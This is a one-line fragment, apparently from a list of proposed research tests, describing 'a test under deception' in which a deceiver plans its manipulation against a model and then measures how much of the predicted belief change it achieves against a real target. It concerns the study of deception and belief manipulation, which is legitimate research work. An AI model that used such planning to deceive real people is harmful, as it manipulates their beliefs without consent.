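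- *A test under deception.* When a deceiver plans against the model, how much of the predicted change in belief does it achieve against the real target?
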